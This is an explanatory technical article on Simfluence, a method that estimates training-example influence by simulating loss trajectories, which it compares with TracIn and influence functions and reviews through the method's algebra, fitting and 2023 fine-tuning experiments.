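# Simfluence: estimating the influence of training examples by simulating training runs

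## What does Simfluence predict, and why might one score per example not be enough?

Simfluence, a method developed by Guu, Webson and colleagues at Google Research and Brown University (2023), traces a machine-learning model's behaviour to its training data. Most earlier methods give each training example a single number for its influence on some prediction. Simfluence instead predicts how the model's error on a chosen example would rise and fall, step by step, if the model trained on a given sequence of data.

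Simfluence is a method for training-data attribution (TDA), which estimates how individual training examples affect what a trained model does. Any TDA method requires choosing what behaviour to explain, what to trace it to, and how to measure the influence (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Data Attribution*). Simfluence and its competitors mostly explain the same behaviour (the model's error on one example) and trace it to the same source (individual training examples), but they measure the influence differently.

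A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions. Training adjusts them in small steps, each using a small set of examples called a batch. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point in training.

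The test example is the example whose loss we want to explain, whether or not it belongs to a test set. A training example that lowers this loss is called a proponent, and one that raises it is called an opponent.

### Three ways to score a training example

The most direct way to measure a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model with and without the example, using the same settings and starting parameters, and takes the difference in test loss. This requires a lot of compute. To check the effects of just 50 examples on GPT-2, a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs, because it repeats every removal over 50 random seeds to average out noise. Most attribution methods exist to avoid this retraining.

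TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, watches a single run. Write $L_t(z)$ for the loss on test example $z$ after step $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_i$ for the steps that used training example $z_i$. The idealized version of the score is

$$\text{TracIn-Ideal}(z_i, z) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} \left[ L_{t-1}(z) - L_t(z) \right].$$

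The formula adds up the drops in test loss at the steps where the model trained on $z_i$. This requires measuring the test loss before and after each of those steps, so the test example has to be chosen before training starts. It also requires batches of one example, because Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its examples.

TracIn-CP ("CP" for checkpoint) is the cheaper version:

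$$\text{TracIn-CP}(z_i, z) = \sum_{t \in \text{checkpoints}} \eta_t \, \nabla L_t(z_i) \cdot \nabla L_t(z),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. A plain gradient step on $z_i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L_t(z_i)$. If the step is small, the loss on $z$ then falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when both examples pull the parameters the same way. The real run probably used some other example at that moment, so the formula adds up hypothetical steps, not observed ones. In exchange it needs only saved checkpoints, and one can pick the test example afterwards.

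The influence function is older. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning from robust statistics. In the form that Guu and colleagues use, it is

$$\text{Influence}(z_i, z) = \nabla L(z_i, \theta_T)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \theta_T),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the final set of parameters and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The idea is to give $z_i$ very slightly more weight in training and work out how far the best-fitting parameters would shift, and with them the test loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists the shift. Koh and Liang's own formula carries a minus sign, because it gives the change in loss from adding weight; without the sign, a positive score marks a proponent, as in TracIn. Removing an example from a training set of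 $n$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the score divided by $n$ estimates the leave-one-out effect.

The influence function can be computed from the final model and the training data, without a record of the training run. Its derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression on handwritten digits, where Koh and Liang found that influence estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining, but they generally don't hold for deep networks.

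### Where the scores have to add up

All three scores are additive, meaning the influence of a set of examples is the sum of its members' influences, but this assumption enters in different places.

In TracIn-Ideal, each training step uses exactly one example, so the scores of all training examples sum to the total fall in test loss over the run, as Pruthi and colleagues prove. This result requires no further assumption for the run that took place. Using a score to predict what an example would contribute to a different run, with other data or in another order, assumes that its contribution would stay the same. Using TracIn-CP scores this way requires the same assumption and adds approximation error.

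Influence functions are additive because they extrapolate in a straight line. The formula is exact for an infinitesimal change in the training examples' weights, but removing a whole group is a large change. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that additivity is "a consequence of the first-order approximation" and that the effects of real retraining need not be additive.

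Additive scores are practical because they make influential examples easy to select. To find the 100 most influential, we sort the examples by score and take the top 100, and the same list works for any other number. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this shortcut as ignoring every interaction between examples and counting near-duplicates repeatedly.

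### Redundant examples

Suppose two training examples, A and B, are identical. The test loss starts at 4, falls to 1 after training on A, and then falls to 0.9 after training on B. TracIn-Ideal gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 0.1, and would swap the scores if B came first. Leave-one-out retraining gives each a score of 0.1, because training on the other copy still brings the loss down to 1. Removing both raises the loss by 3.1. No fixed pair of scores can fit all of these results, because each score would have to be 0.1 to match the effect of removing one example, but the two would have to sum to 3.1 to match the effect of removing both.

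Guu and colleagues' main objection to giving each example a single score is that it misrepresents redundant examples. They argue that influence functions split the credit evenly among such examples, so a hundred examples that teach the same essential thing may all rank below one that teaches something minor but unique. TracIn-Ideal tends to give the credit to whichever example came first, which hides that later ones are equally valuable.

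On real data, this matters less than the toy case suggests if the aim is only to rank groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, with groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They made most of the groups coherent, for instance by clustering similar examples, to make the test harder. They then retrained without each group. The summed scores ranked the groups almost correctly, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect ranking), but they were often far from the true effect and usually too small.

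Koh and colleagues also worked out why copies cause a shortfall. For a simple two-class model, removing $k$ identical copies of one example changes a test prediction by approximately

$$\frac{\text{sum of the } k \text{ influence scores}}{1 - k h},$$

where $h$ measures how much a single copy does to hold the model in place. If $h$ is 0.15, removing one copy has about 1.2 times the predicted effect, but removing five has four times the predicted effect. The fewer similar examples remain, the worse the additive estimate gets. When one adds a group instead of removing it, the error flips and the sum tends to be too high.

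These experiments used only logistic regression and its multi-class version, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the high correlations would carry over to neural networks. Their theory doesn't guarantee that they would, and they constructed artificial cases in which the ranking fails. Heo and colleagues later added a term for each pair of examples in a group, which measures how similarly the two affect the test loss. Across six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, the corrected scores ranked the true effects of removing groups substantially better than the plain sums did.

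### Examples that work only together

The opposite failure occurs when examples are worth more together than apart. Guu and colleagues give the case of a model that learns from one example that Paris is in France and from another that France is in Europe. Together these may be enough for it to learn that Paris is in Europe, while either alone would not be. An additive score has to credit each example with some fixed share of a gain that neither produces by itself. (The specific simulator in the 2023 paper cannot represent this case either, as its authors acknowledge.)

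Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, compared additive and non-additive predictors in such a setting. They trained small transformers to chain three arithmetic relations, each of which appears in several interchangeable groups of training data. A model needs at least one group for every relation, and further groups for the same relation are redundant. They trained separate models on 1,024 subsets of 24 groups and fitted predictors of the outcome. A predictor that let groups interact had 89% less error on unseen subsets than an additive one.

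They designed that task to contain strong interactions, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical gain. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual associations, allowing interactions raised the share of variance explained from 0.58 to 0.67. That is a real improvement, but the additive predictor already explained most of the variance.

### The order of training

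A single score per example also can't represent the effect of the order of the training data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how much order matters by training pairs of small image classifiers that differed only in the order of their training data and comparing the influence scores from the two models. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each pair's scores on two handwriting datasets, MNIST (digits) and CoMNIST (letters).

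| Score | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Influence function | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| TracIn-Ideal | 0.432 | 0.497 |
| TracIn-CP | 0.954 | 0.953 |

The top row shows that leave-one-out retraining, which researchers often use as the standard for judging other methods, gives scores that hardly agree when it is repeated. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because these classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate and dropping one example in about a thousand leaves very little change to measure. But K and Søgaard argue that an example's effect also depends on the state of the model when the example is used and on the other examples in the data, so there is no single true influence for a score to estimate.

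TracIn-CP looks much more stable, but this is partly because K and Søgaard computed it from checkpoints saved after each full pass through the data, which makes it fairly insensitive to what happened within a pass. That is useful for someone who wants to ignore the order of examples, but not for someone who wants to know what a different order would do.

K and Søgaard's remedy was to average scores over many runs with different data orders and starting points. With 20 models in each average, the agreement for TracIn-Ideal rose to 0.71 on MNIST and 0.87 on CoMNIST, while leave-one-out scores stayed close to zero. Other researchers instead tie influence to one moment in training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) uses a trajectory-specific form of leave-one-out, which drops an example from one step of one run and tracks the effect to the end of the run. *Data Attribution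 in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate line of research, in which researchers reject the view that attribution should ignore the order of the data.

### The simulation task

Guu and colleagues keep the order and make it an input. They define a curriculum as the full sequence of training batches, $c = (c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_T)$, where $c_t$ lists the examples that the model uses at step $t$. A training-run simulator $\mathcal{S}$ takes the curriculum and the loss on the test example before training begins, and returns a predicted loss for every step:

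$$\mathcal{S}(c, L_0(z)) \mapsto \hat{L}_1(z), \hat{L}_2(z), \ldots, \hat{L}_T(z).$$

Simfluence predicts a loss trajectory for a test example, which shows the final loss and the steps at which the loss would rise or fall. The definition doesn't require training examples' effects to add up, so the same training example may change the loss a lot in one curriculum and hardly at all in another.

A user can ask questions about the data by editing the curriculum and running the simulator again. The user can delete a group of examples from every batch to predict what would have happened without them, swap batches to predict whether training on one set before another would have been better, or place an example in ten batches to predict the effect of ten copies. In each case the answer is the difference between two predicted trajectories, and the user does not need to define "influence" beforehand.

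Simfluence's predictions can also be checked directly. A real model can train on any curriculum that can be simulated, so a researcher can carry out the run, record the test loss after each step and compare the actual curve with the predicted one. Leave-one-out retraining is a special case of this check, in which the new run differs from an earlier one by a single example. Actual training is the perfect simulator, so the only reason to want another is speed. Guu and colleagues want a simulator that learns from the records of earlier runs and gives answers in seconds instead of hours or days.

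This check is imperfect because two real runs on the same curriculum can still differ, for instance if they start from different random parameters. A simulator that receives only the curriculum and the initial loss cannot predict all of that variation. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which tests a different attribution method by retraining, avoids this problem by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the model's output varies only with the weight given to each example.

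## How does the Simfluence-Linear simulator work?

Guu and colleagues built a simple simulator for this task, Simfluence-Linear. It predicts the next loss on a test example from the current loss and the training examples in the next batch:

$$L_t(z) = \alpha(c_t)\, L_{t-1}(z) + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} A_i, \qquad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} B_i.$$

Each training example $z_i$ has two parameters. The multiplicative influence $A_i$ scales the current loss, and the additive influence $B_i$ shifts it by a fixed amount. If a batch has a multiplicative factor of $\alpha = 0.5$ and an additive term of $\beta = -2.1$, the loss halves and then drops by 2.1, so a loss of 10 becomes 2.9.

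The simulator starts with the loss measured before training, applies the formula to the first batch, uses the result as the starting loss for the second batch, and so on. This takes very little compute. In *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2024) measured about 0.1 seconds per sample for Simfluence-Linear, against 153 seconds for TracIn-CP.

Guu and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. Simfluence-Additive fixes $\alpha$ at 1, so a batch changes the loss by the same amount regardless of the loss's current value. Simfluence-Multiplicative fixes $\beta$ at 0, so a batch can only scale the loss.

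### What the parameters mean

$A_i$ and $B_i$ describe the effect of one training example on one test example. A sentence about Paris may lower the loss on a question about France and have no effect on a question about arithmetic, so the two questions need different values. The formula doesn't use the content of either example, so each test example needs its own simulator, with $2n$ parameters for $n$ training examples. Covering 50 test examples and 100 training examples takes 10,000 parameters, although the same training runs can provide the data for all 50 simulators.

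The meaning of $A_i$ also depends on the batch size. With one example per batch, an example that has no effect has $A_i = 1$ and $B_i = 0$. With $k$ examples per batch, the values of $A_i$ must sum to 1 for the loss to stay the same, so a neutral example has $A_i = 1/k$. In a batch of two, $A_i = 0.5$ is neutral, but in a batch of one it halves the loss. Changing the batch size in a simulation therefore requires rescaling the parameters. If the fitting runs used batches of four, neutral examples have $A_i = 0.25$, and a batch of eight such examples would double the predicted loss at every step.

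### Fitting by ridge regression

Every recorded step of a past run gives one equation, because the batch and the losses before and after it are all known. The unknown parameters enter these equations linearly, so linear regression can estimate them. Guu and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_{t} \left( L_t(z) - \alpha(c_t) L_{t-1}(z) - \beta(c_t) \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( A_i^2 + B_i^2 \right).$$

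The first sum is the squared prediction error over the recorded steps. The second is a penalty on large parameters, which makes this ridge regression, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. To solve the problem, put the losses after each step into a vector $y$ and build a matrix $X$ with one row per recorded step and two columns per training example. If the example was in the batch, its first column holds the loss before the step and its second holds a 1. Otherwise both hold 0. If $w$ lists all the $A_i$ followed by all the $B_i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the best parameters solve the linear system

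$$(X^\top X + \lambda I)\, w = X^\top y.$$

When the loss hardly varies between the steps that used an example, the example's two columns are nearly proportional, and plain regression can return huge values of $A_i$ and $B_i$ that nearly cancel. The ridge penalty makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias.

That bias is a problem here because the penalty pulls $A_i$ towards 0, while a neutral example has $A_i = 1/k$. If an example never appears in the fitting runs, ridge regression sets both its parameters to 0. In a batch with three neutral examples, it then makes $\alpha$ equal to 0.75, so the simulator predicts that the loss will fall by a quarter, even though the fitting runs contain no evidence of the example's effect. Examples that appear only a few times can cause a weaker form of the same error.

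A standard remedy is to penalize distance from a chosen target instead of from zero. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) uses this form of ridge regression to carry estimates over from earlier datasets. For Simfluence-Linear, the natural target would be $1/k$ for each $A_i$ and 0 for each $B_i$. Guu and colleagues used the ordinary penalty and chose $\lambda$ by testing it on held-out runs. This should limit the harm, since a small $\lambda$ shrinks the estimates only slightly.

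### A worked example

With one example per batch, the problem splits into a separate regression for each training example, fitted only to the steps that trained on it. If we plot the loss after each of those steps against the loss before it, $A_i$ is the slope of the best-fitting line and $B_i$ is the intercept.

Suppose the model trains on an example twice. The first time, the test loss goes from 4 to 3. The second time, it starts at 2 and stays at 2. Without a penalty, the parameters must satisfy

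$$4A + B = 3, \qquad 2A + B = 2,$$

which gives $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$.

The formula leaves the loss unchanged when $L = AL + B$, or $L = B/(1-A)$, which is 2 in this case. The example lowers a loss above this value, such as from 10 to 6, and raises a loss below it, such as from 1 to 1.5. Each use halves the distance to 2, so repeated training on this example alone would take the loss from 10 to 6, 4, 3 and then 2.5. The same example can therefore be a proponent early in training and an opponent later, which a single score could not express.

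The penalty can move the break-even point considerably. With $\lambda = 1$, the same two observations give $A = 0.67$ and $B = 0.33$. $A$ rises because ridge regression shrinks the parameters jointly, and a larger slope partly makes up for the smaller intercept. The simulator still predicts a fall from 4 to 3, but it now also predicts a fall from 2 to 1.67, where the real loss did not change. The break-even point drops from 2 to 1. More data would weaken this effect.

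The formula can also predict a negative loss. A training example with $A = 1$ and $B = -10$ changes a predicted loss of 5 to −5, which is impossible for the losses that language models normally train on.

### Errors can build up

The formula receives the true previous loss during fitting but its own previous prediction during simulation, so an error at one simulated step carries into the next. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes this compounding error as a general problem for models that predict one step ahead and then take their own predictions as input.

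In Simfluence-Linear, each step multiplies any existing error in the predicted loss by that step's $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, an early error shrinks to 12% of its size after 20 steps. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, errors persist and accumulate. A small bias in $\alpha$ can be worse. If the true value is 1 at every step but the fitted value is 1.02, the predicted loss after 64 steps, the length of Guu and colleagues' shorter runs, would be about 3.6 times as high as it should be.

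One common response is to fit the same one-step formula by minimizing its errors over many steps at once. That would make fitting more like how people use the simulator, but the predictions would contain products of the parameters, so the simple ridge solution would no longer apply.

### Redundant examples

Guu and colleagues illustrate redundancy with two training examples, both with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$, used one after the other. If the loss starts at 100, the first example reduces it to 50 and the second to 25. Each halves the loss, but the second removes only 25 points because the first has already reduced the loss to 50.

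The formula also handles the two identical examples from the earlier toy case, which took the loss from 4 to 1 and then from 1 to 0.9. If both have $A = 1/30$ and $B = 13/15$, the simulator reproduces the two steps exactly. It predicts a final loss of 1 without one copy and 4 without either, which matches the results of removing one example and of removing both. No pair of additive scores could match both results. However, a line can pass through any two points with different starting losses, so the case shows what the formula can represent but isn't evidence of how often real examples behave this way.

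### When order changes the final loss

In the halving example, the final loss is 25 whichever example comes first. The order of any two purely multiplicative examples doesn't affect the final loss, because $A_1 A_2 L = A_2 A_1 L$, but it does affect how much each one changes the loss. If one example has $A = 0.5$ and the other has $A = 0.8$, a loss of 100 ends at 40 in either order, but the example with $A = 0.5$ removes 50 points if it goes first and 40 if it goes second. A purely additive example changes the loss by the same amount wherever it comes in the order.

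Order affects the final loss only when the two kinds of influence mix. Guu and colleagues do not work out when this happens, but it follows from their formula. Take one example with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$, which halves the loss, and another with $A = 1$ and $B = -10$, which subtracts 10. Starting from 100:

| Order | After the first example | After the second example |
|---|---|---|
| Halve, then subtract | 50 | 40 |
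| Subtract, then halve | 90 | 45 |

Subtracting first is worse because the later halving also halves the benefit of the subtraction.

For two examples in general, training on example 1 and then example 2 gives

$$A_2(A_1 L + B_1) + B_2 = A_1 A_2 L + A_2 B_1 + B_2,$$

and the reverse order gives

$$A_1 A_2 L + A_1 B_2 + B_1.$$

The terms in $L$ are the same, so the two results are equal exactly when

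$$B_2(1 - A_1) = B_1(1 - A_2).$$

If neither $A_1$ nor $A_2$ equals 1, dividing both sides by $(1-A_1)(1-A_2)$ gives $B_1/(1-A_1) = B_2/(1-A_2)$, so order doesn't matter when the two examples have the same break-even point. When the break-even points differ and both values of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, the predicted final loss is lower if the example with the lower break-even point comes last. For a set of such examples, each used once, sorting from the highest break-even point to the lowest therefore minimizes the predicted final loss.

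In the simulator, swapping two neighbouring examples changes the loss right after them by the same amount whether training starts from a loss of 100 or 1,000, because the starting loss cancels out. In the case above, the gap between the two orders is always 5. In real training, the gap may depend on the starting loss. Each later batch multiplies the simulated gap by its own $\alpha$, so an early swap has little effect on the final loss if the product of these $\alpha$ values is small.

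The same algebra applies to each larger batch as a whole, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in place of $A$ and $B$. The examples within a batch have no order.

### How much data the simulator needs

There are $2n$ unknowns, so without a penalty the regression needs at least $2n$ recorded steps to have a unique solution. Guu and colleagues identify two further requirements. Each training example must appear in at least two recorded steps, because one point can't determine both a slope and an intercept. The test loss must vary, because at a constant loss of 4, multiplying by 0.5 has the same effect as subtracting 2. With batches of one, a single run with two passes through the data or two runs with one pass each can be enough.

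With larger batches, the runs must also mix the examples in different ways. If two examples always appear together, regression can estimate only their joint effect. Guu and colleagues construct a curriculum that works with exactly $2n$ steps. They divide the data into groups of $k+1$ examples, run $k+1$ batches for each group, leaving out a different example each time, and then repeat the whole sequence once. In practice, random shuffling provides the mixing.

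A penalty makes the solution unique even with no data, but that solution contains no information about the examples. Guu and colleagues report that between $20n$ and $60n$ training steps were more than sufficient in their experiments. This range fits their setup if each use of a single example counts as a step, since their fitting runs used each example about 20 times on average in the largest experiment and about 51 times in the others. They trained in batches of four, so they made between $5n$ and $13n$ parameter updates.

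These needs grow in proportion to $n$. This is manageable when a team repeatedly fine-tunes a model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, but much harder when pretraining large language models, where a single run may take months, as Guu and colleagues note.

Measuring the test loss before and after every step can also take a lot of computation. Guu and colleagues suggest measuring it only every $H$ steps and doing $H$ times as many runs or passes, which saves no training. Liu and colleagues, who developed GPTfluence as a successor to Simfluence-Linear, tried recording the loss only every tenth step and using that value for the neighbouring steps. This cut the time to collect the data by almost 90%. GPTfluence became less accurate, but its error over the whole run remained comparable to that of Simfluence-Linear.

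### Uses beyond gradient descent

Simfluence-Linear needs only a list of the examples used at each training step and a measurement after each step, so it can be fitted without gradients or access to the model's weights. The measurement can be a loss or another metric. Liu and colleagues fitted Simfluence-Linear to BLEU and ROUGE-L, which score generated text by its overlap with a reference text. Across three model sizes and two text-generation tasks, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and true final scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87.

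Guu and colleagues suggest that the simulator could also apply to in-context learning and reinforcement learning, but they tested neither. During in-context learning, a language model performs a task based on examples in its prompt, and its weights don't change. *Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering a fixed set of such examples changed performance about as much as choosing different ones. It is therefore reasonable to try a simulator that takes order into account, but it is an open question whether two parameters per example would capture these effects.

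Simfluence looks less promising for reinforcement learning, where a model (the agent) learns from the outcomes of its own actions. Each episode changes the agent, and therefore the episodes it generates later, but Simfluence treats the full sequence of data as fixed. It can simulate what would happen if the agent skipped one episode and then trained on the same later episodes, but in reality the later episodes would have been different. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that information from such fixed replays can't in general recover the true effect, and gives a case in which the replay effect and the true effect have opposite signs. Agents also often generate new episodes throughout training, so most episodes would appear in fewer than the two steps that the regression requires.

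### What the simulator cannot express

The current test loss is the simulator's only record of what the model has learned, so it fails on the earlier example of two facts about Paris and France that are useful only together. Suppose the loss on "Paris is in Europe" starts at 4, stays at 4 after either fact alone, and falls to 1 after both. Because the loss is still 4 after the first fact, the simulator must predict the same result for the second fact as if the first had never appeared. If the fitting runs include the second fact both with and without the first, the regression can only fit a compromise between the two results.

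The same limitation affects how the simulator handles redundancy. In the earlier case of two identical examples, the second copy lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.9. If an unrelated example had brought the loss down to 1 instead, the copy might teach the model something new and lower the loss much further, but the simulator would still predict 0.9. It models diminishing returns as the loss falls, but doesn't account for which examples resemble each other.

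Guu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training depends on the model's weights, the learning rate and the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, often using a running average of past gradients). Simfluence-Linear ignores all three. For instance, if the learning rate falls during training, an example will usually have a smaller effect late in a run than early on, even at the same test loss. The simulator's fitted parameters average over such differences, so they may not carry over to a run with a different learning-rate schedule.

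Guu and colleagues stress that these limits apply to Simfluence-Linear, not to the general task. A simulator could keep a longer record, but just adding more past losses doesn't seem to help much. When Liu and colleagues let GPTfluence use up to ten previous losses instead of one, its error over the whole run barely changed on either of two tasks. Its ranking of final losses improved on one task, from a correlation of 0.746 to 0.785, but not on the other. A longer record of losses would make no difference in the Paris case, because every earlier loss is also 4.

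## How does it compare with TracIn and influence functions?

To compare Simfluence-Linear with methods that produce scores, Guu and colleagues turn each score into a simulator. They show that TracIn and influence functions are both forms of Simfluence-Additive, the reduced version in which each training example shifts the loss by a fixed amount $B_i$. The methods differ in the losses they use to estimate $B_i$.

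### The older methods as additive simulators

With $\alpha = 1$, one example per batch and no ridge penalty, fitting the simulator means choosing the $B_i$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} \left( L_t(z) - L_{t-1}(z) - B_i \right)^2.$$

The best constant is the average change in loss over the steps that used $z_i$:

$$B_i = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_i|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} \left[ L_{t-1}(z) - L_t(z) \right] = -\frac{\text{TracIn-Ideal}(z_i, z)}{|\mathcal{T}_i|}.$$

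Apart from the sign, this is the TracIn-Ideal score divided by the number of times the model used the example. The division doesn't affect the ranking if the run used every example equally often, but otherwise it can. An example that lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of four uses has a higher TracIn-Ideal score than one that lowers it by 0.3 on its only use, but the second has the larger effect per use. A simulator needs the effect per use because the curriculum already specifies how often each example appears.

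TracIn-Ideal scores add up to the total fall in loss, so this simulator always predicts the final loss exactly on the run that supplied the data. It therefore has to be tested on other runs.

TracIn-CP replaces the observed changes in loss with estimates computed from gradients at saved checkpoints. The average of these estimates is $B_i$, which again equals the TracIn-CP score up to sign and scale. One could fit both parameters of Simfluence-Linear to the same estimated losses, and it too would then need only checkpoints. Guu and colleagues define this version but report no results for it.

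For influence functions, the imagined step is a Newton step, which uses the inverse Hessian in place of a learning rate, and it starts from the final checkpoint:

$$\theta_{T+1} = \theta_T - H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i, \theta_T).$$

A first-order estimate of the resulting change in test loss gives $B_i = -\text{Influence}(z_i, z)$.

This match is looser than the other two. Koh and Liang divide the score by $n$ to estimate the effect of removing one example, and a usable simulator would have to divide $B_i$ by $n$ too. The simulator would also apply an effect estimated at the end of training to every earlier step.

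Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive influence functions from the training run itself. They track how a small change in one example's weight carries through all later steps, and they average over a stretch of training in which the gradients and the Hessian stay roughly constant. If the stretch has $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the example's gradient ends up with a weight proportional to

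$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

in a direction where the loss has curvature $\sigma$. In sharply curved directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, as in the influence function. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, the summed learning rate, which is the weight TracIn-CP gives to every direction. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, the weight is about 1 where the curvature is 1 and nearly 10 where it is 0.001. TracIn-CP would use 10 in both cases, because it ignores the way later steps partly undo earlier ones. Simfluence-Linear has a crude version of this fading, since later values of $\alpha$ below 1 shrink the effect of an earlier example on the predicted loss. Simfluence-Additive has none.

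### The 2023 experiments

Guu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, T0 3B and T5-LMA XL, on three tasks: deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE), picking the sentence that should come next (COPA), and working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande). They used both full-model tuning, which updates all the parameters, and IA3, which updates only a small number of them.

All runs used batches of four examples. Each COPA or RTE run made four passes through 64 examples drawn at random from a pool of 100, for a total of 64 steps. Each Winogrande run made one and a half passes through 1,024 examples from a pool of 1,536, for a total of 384 steps. There were seven combinations of task, model and tuning method, with 32 runs each, of which 20 were used to fit the simulators, 2 to choose the strength of the ridge penalty, and 10 were held out for testing.

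The first measure of accuracy is all-steps MSE, the squared difference between the predicted and true loss, averaged over all steps and test examples. The second is final-step Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted and true rankings of the test examples by their loss at the end of a run. The table gives the results for T0 with IA3. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten held-out runs.

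| Method | COPA, MSE | COPA, Spearman | RTE, MSE | RTE, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn-CP (10 checkpoints) | 5.873 ± 0.307 | 0.448 ± 0.079 | 3.317 ± 0.323 | 0.040 ± 0.202 |
| Simfluence-Additive | 2.506 ± 0.491 | 0.786 ± 0.065 | 3.096 ± 3.161 | 0.543 ± 0.288 |
| Simfluence-Multiplicative | 1.557 ± 0.469 | 0.763 ± 0.046 | 5.818 ± 14.311 | 0.599 ± 0.182 |
| Simfluence-Linear | 1.503 ± 0.494 | 0.886 ± 0.033 | 0.819 ± 1.222 | 0.887 ± 0.080 |

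The paper's headline result is that Simfluence-Linear reduces the error by 75% and doubles the correlation compared with TracIn-CP. On COPA, its error is 40% lower than Simfluence-Additive's, and its correlation is 0.886 rather than 0.786. The additive variant, which has no multiplicative influence, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the error reduction relative to TracIn-CP on COPA. On RTE, the additive variant hardly reduced the average error, and nearly all of the gain came from combining additive and multiplicative influence.

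TracIn-CP's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with optimizers such as Adam or Adafactor, which take steps of a very different size. Its predicted loss curves often had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale, so Guu and colleagues multiplied them by the factor that best fit the true losses. This gave TracIn-CP an advantage in the comparison, and they acknowledge that such rescaling would be impossible in a real forecast.

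TracIn-CP was also at a disadvantage because its formula wasn't adapted to the optimizer, as Pruthi and colleagues had noted it should be. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, which changes which parts of the gradient matter most, and a single scaling factor can't correct for that. An adapted version might have done better. Using every training step from all 20 runs instead of 10 checkpoints barely reduced the error on COPA (to 5.792) and increased it on RTE, so a shortage of checkpoints was not the main problem. The gradient estimate can work well elsewhere. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step.

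Guu and colleagues label the additive variant "TracIn-Ideal" in their tables, but it differs from the method Pruthi and colleagues defined under that name, which uses a single run with one example per batch. The variant in the experiments used batches of four, a tuned penalty and 20 runs, with regression to divide each batch's effect among its examples. It more closely resembles the averaged scores K and Søgaard proposed to reduce instability. The variant is probably a stronger competitor than the original, which makes Simfluence-Linear's advantage over it more impressive, but the experiments don't show how well the original TracIn-Ideal would predict a new run.

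### Weaker results and large spreads

Simfluence-Linear's correlations were highest for the two combinations in the table, the only ones that include TracIn-CP. With full-model tuning, its correlation for T0 was 0.628 on COPA and 0.813 on RTE, and for T5-LMA it was 0.565 on COPA and 0.399 on RTE. On Winogrande, the largest experiment, it was 0.383. Guu and colleagues do not explain these differences.

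Simfluence-Linear had the lowest average error in all seven combinations, but not always the best ranking correlation. For T5-LMA on COPA, the multiplicative variant had a correlation of 0.672, well above Simfluence-Linear's 0.565. For T0 with full tuning on COPA, the two were nearly equal.

Some of the averages are also unreliable. For T0 with full tuning on RTE, Simfluence-Linear's error averaged 6.709 with a standard deviation of 14.756, against an average of 7.385 for the additive variant. A standard deviation more than twice the average suggests that a few runs had very large errors. Nine runs with an error near 2 and one near 49, for example, would give similar figures. The 0.676 difference between the two variants is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The standard deviations may also understate the uncertainty, because all ten held-out runs tested simulators fitted to the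 same 20 runs, and fitting to a different set could have changed every result.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the curriculum?

Final-step Spearman correlation measures how well a method ranks test examples by their final loss within a run, and some test examples may be hard for the model regardless of its training data. Suppose three test examples usually finish with losses of about 0.1, 1 and 3, and changing the curriculum moves each loss by at most 0.2. A predictor that always outputs 0.1, 1 and 3 would rank them perfectly in every run without using the curriculum. Simfluence-Linear can learn such typical losses because it fits a separate simulator to each test example's past losses. The tables include no baseline that doesn't use the curriculum, so it is unclear how much of a correlation like 0.886 reflects the influence of particular training examples.

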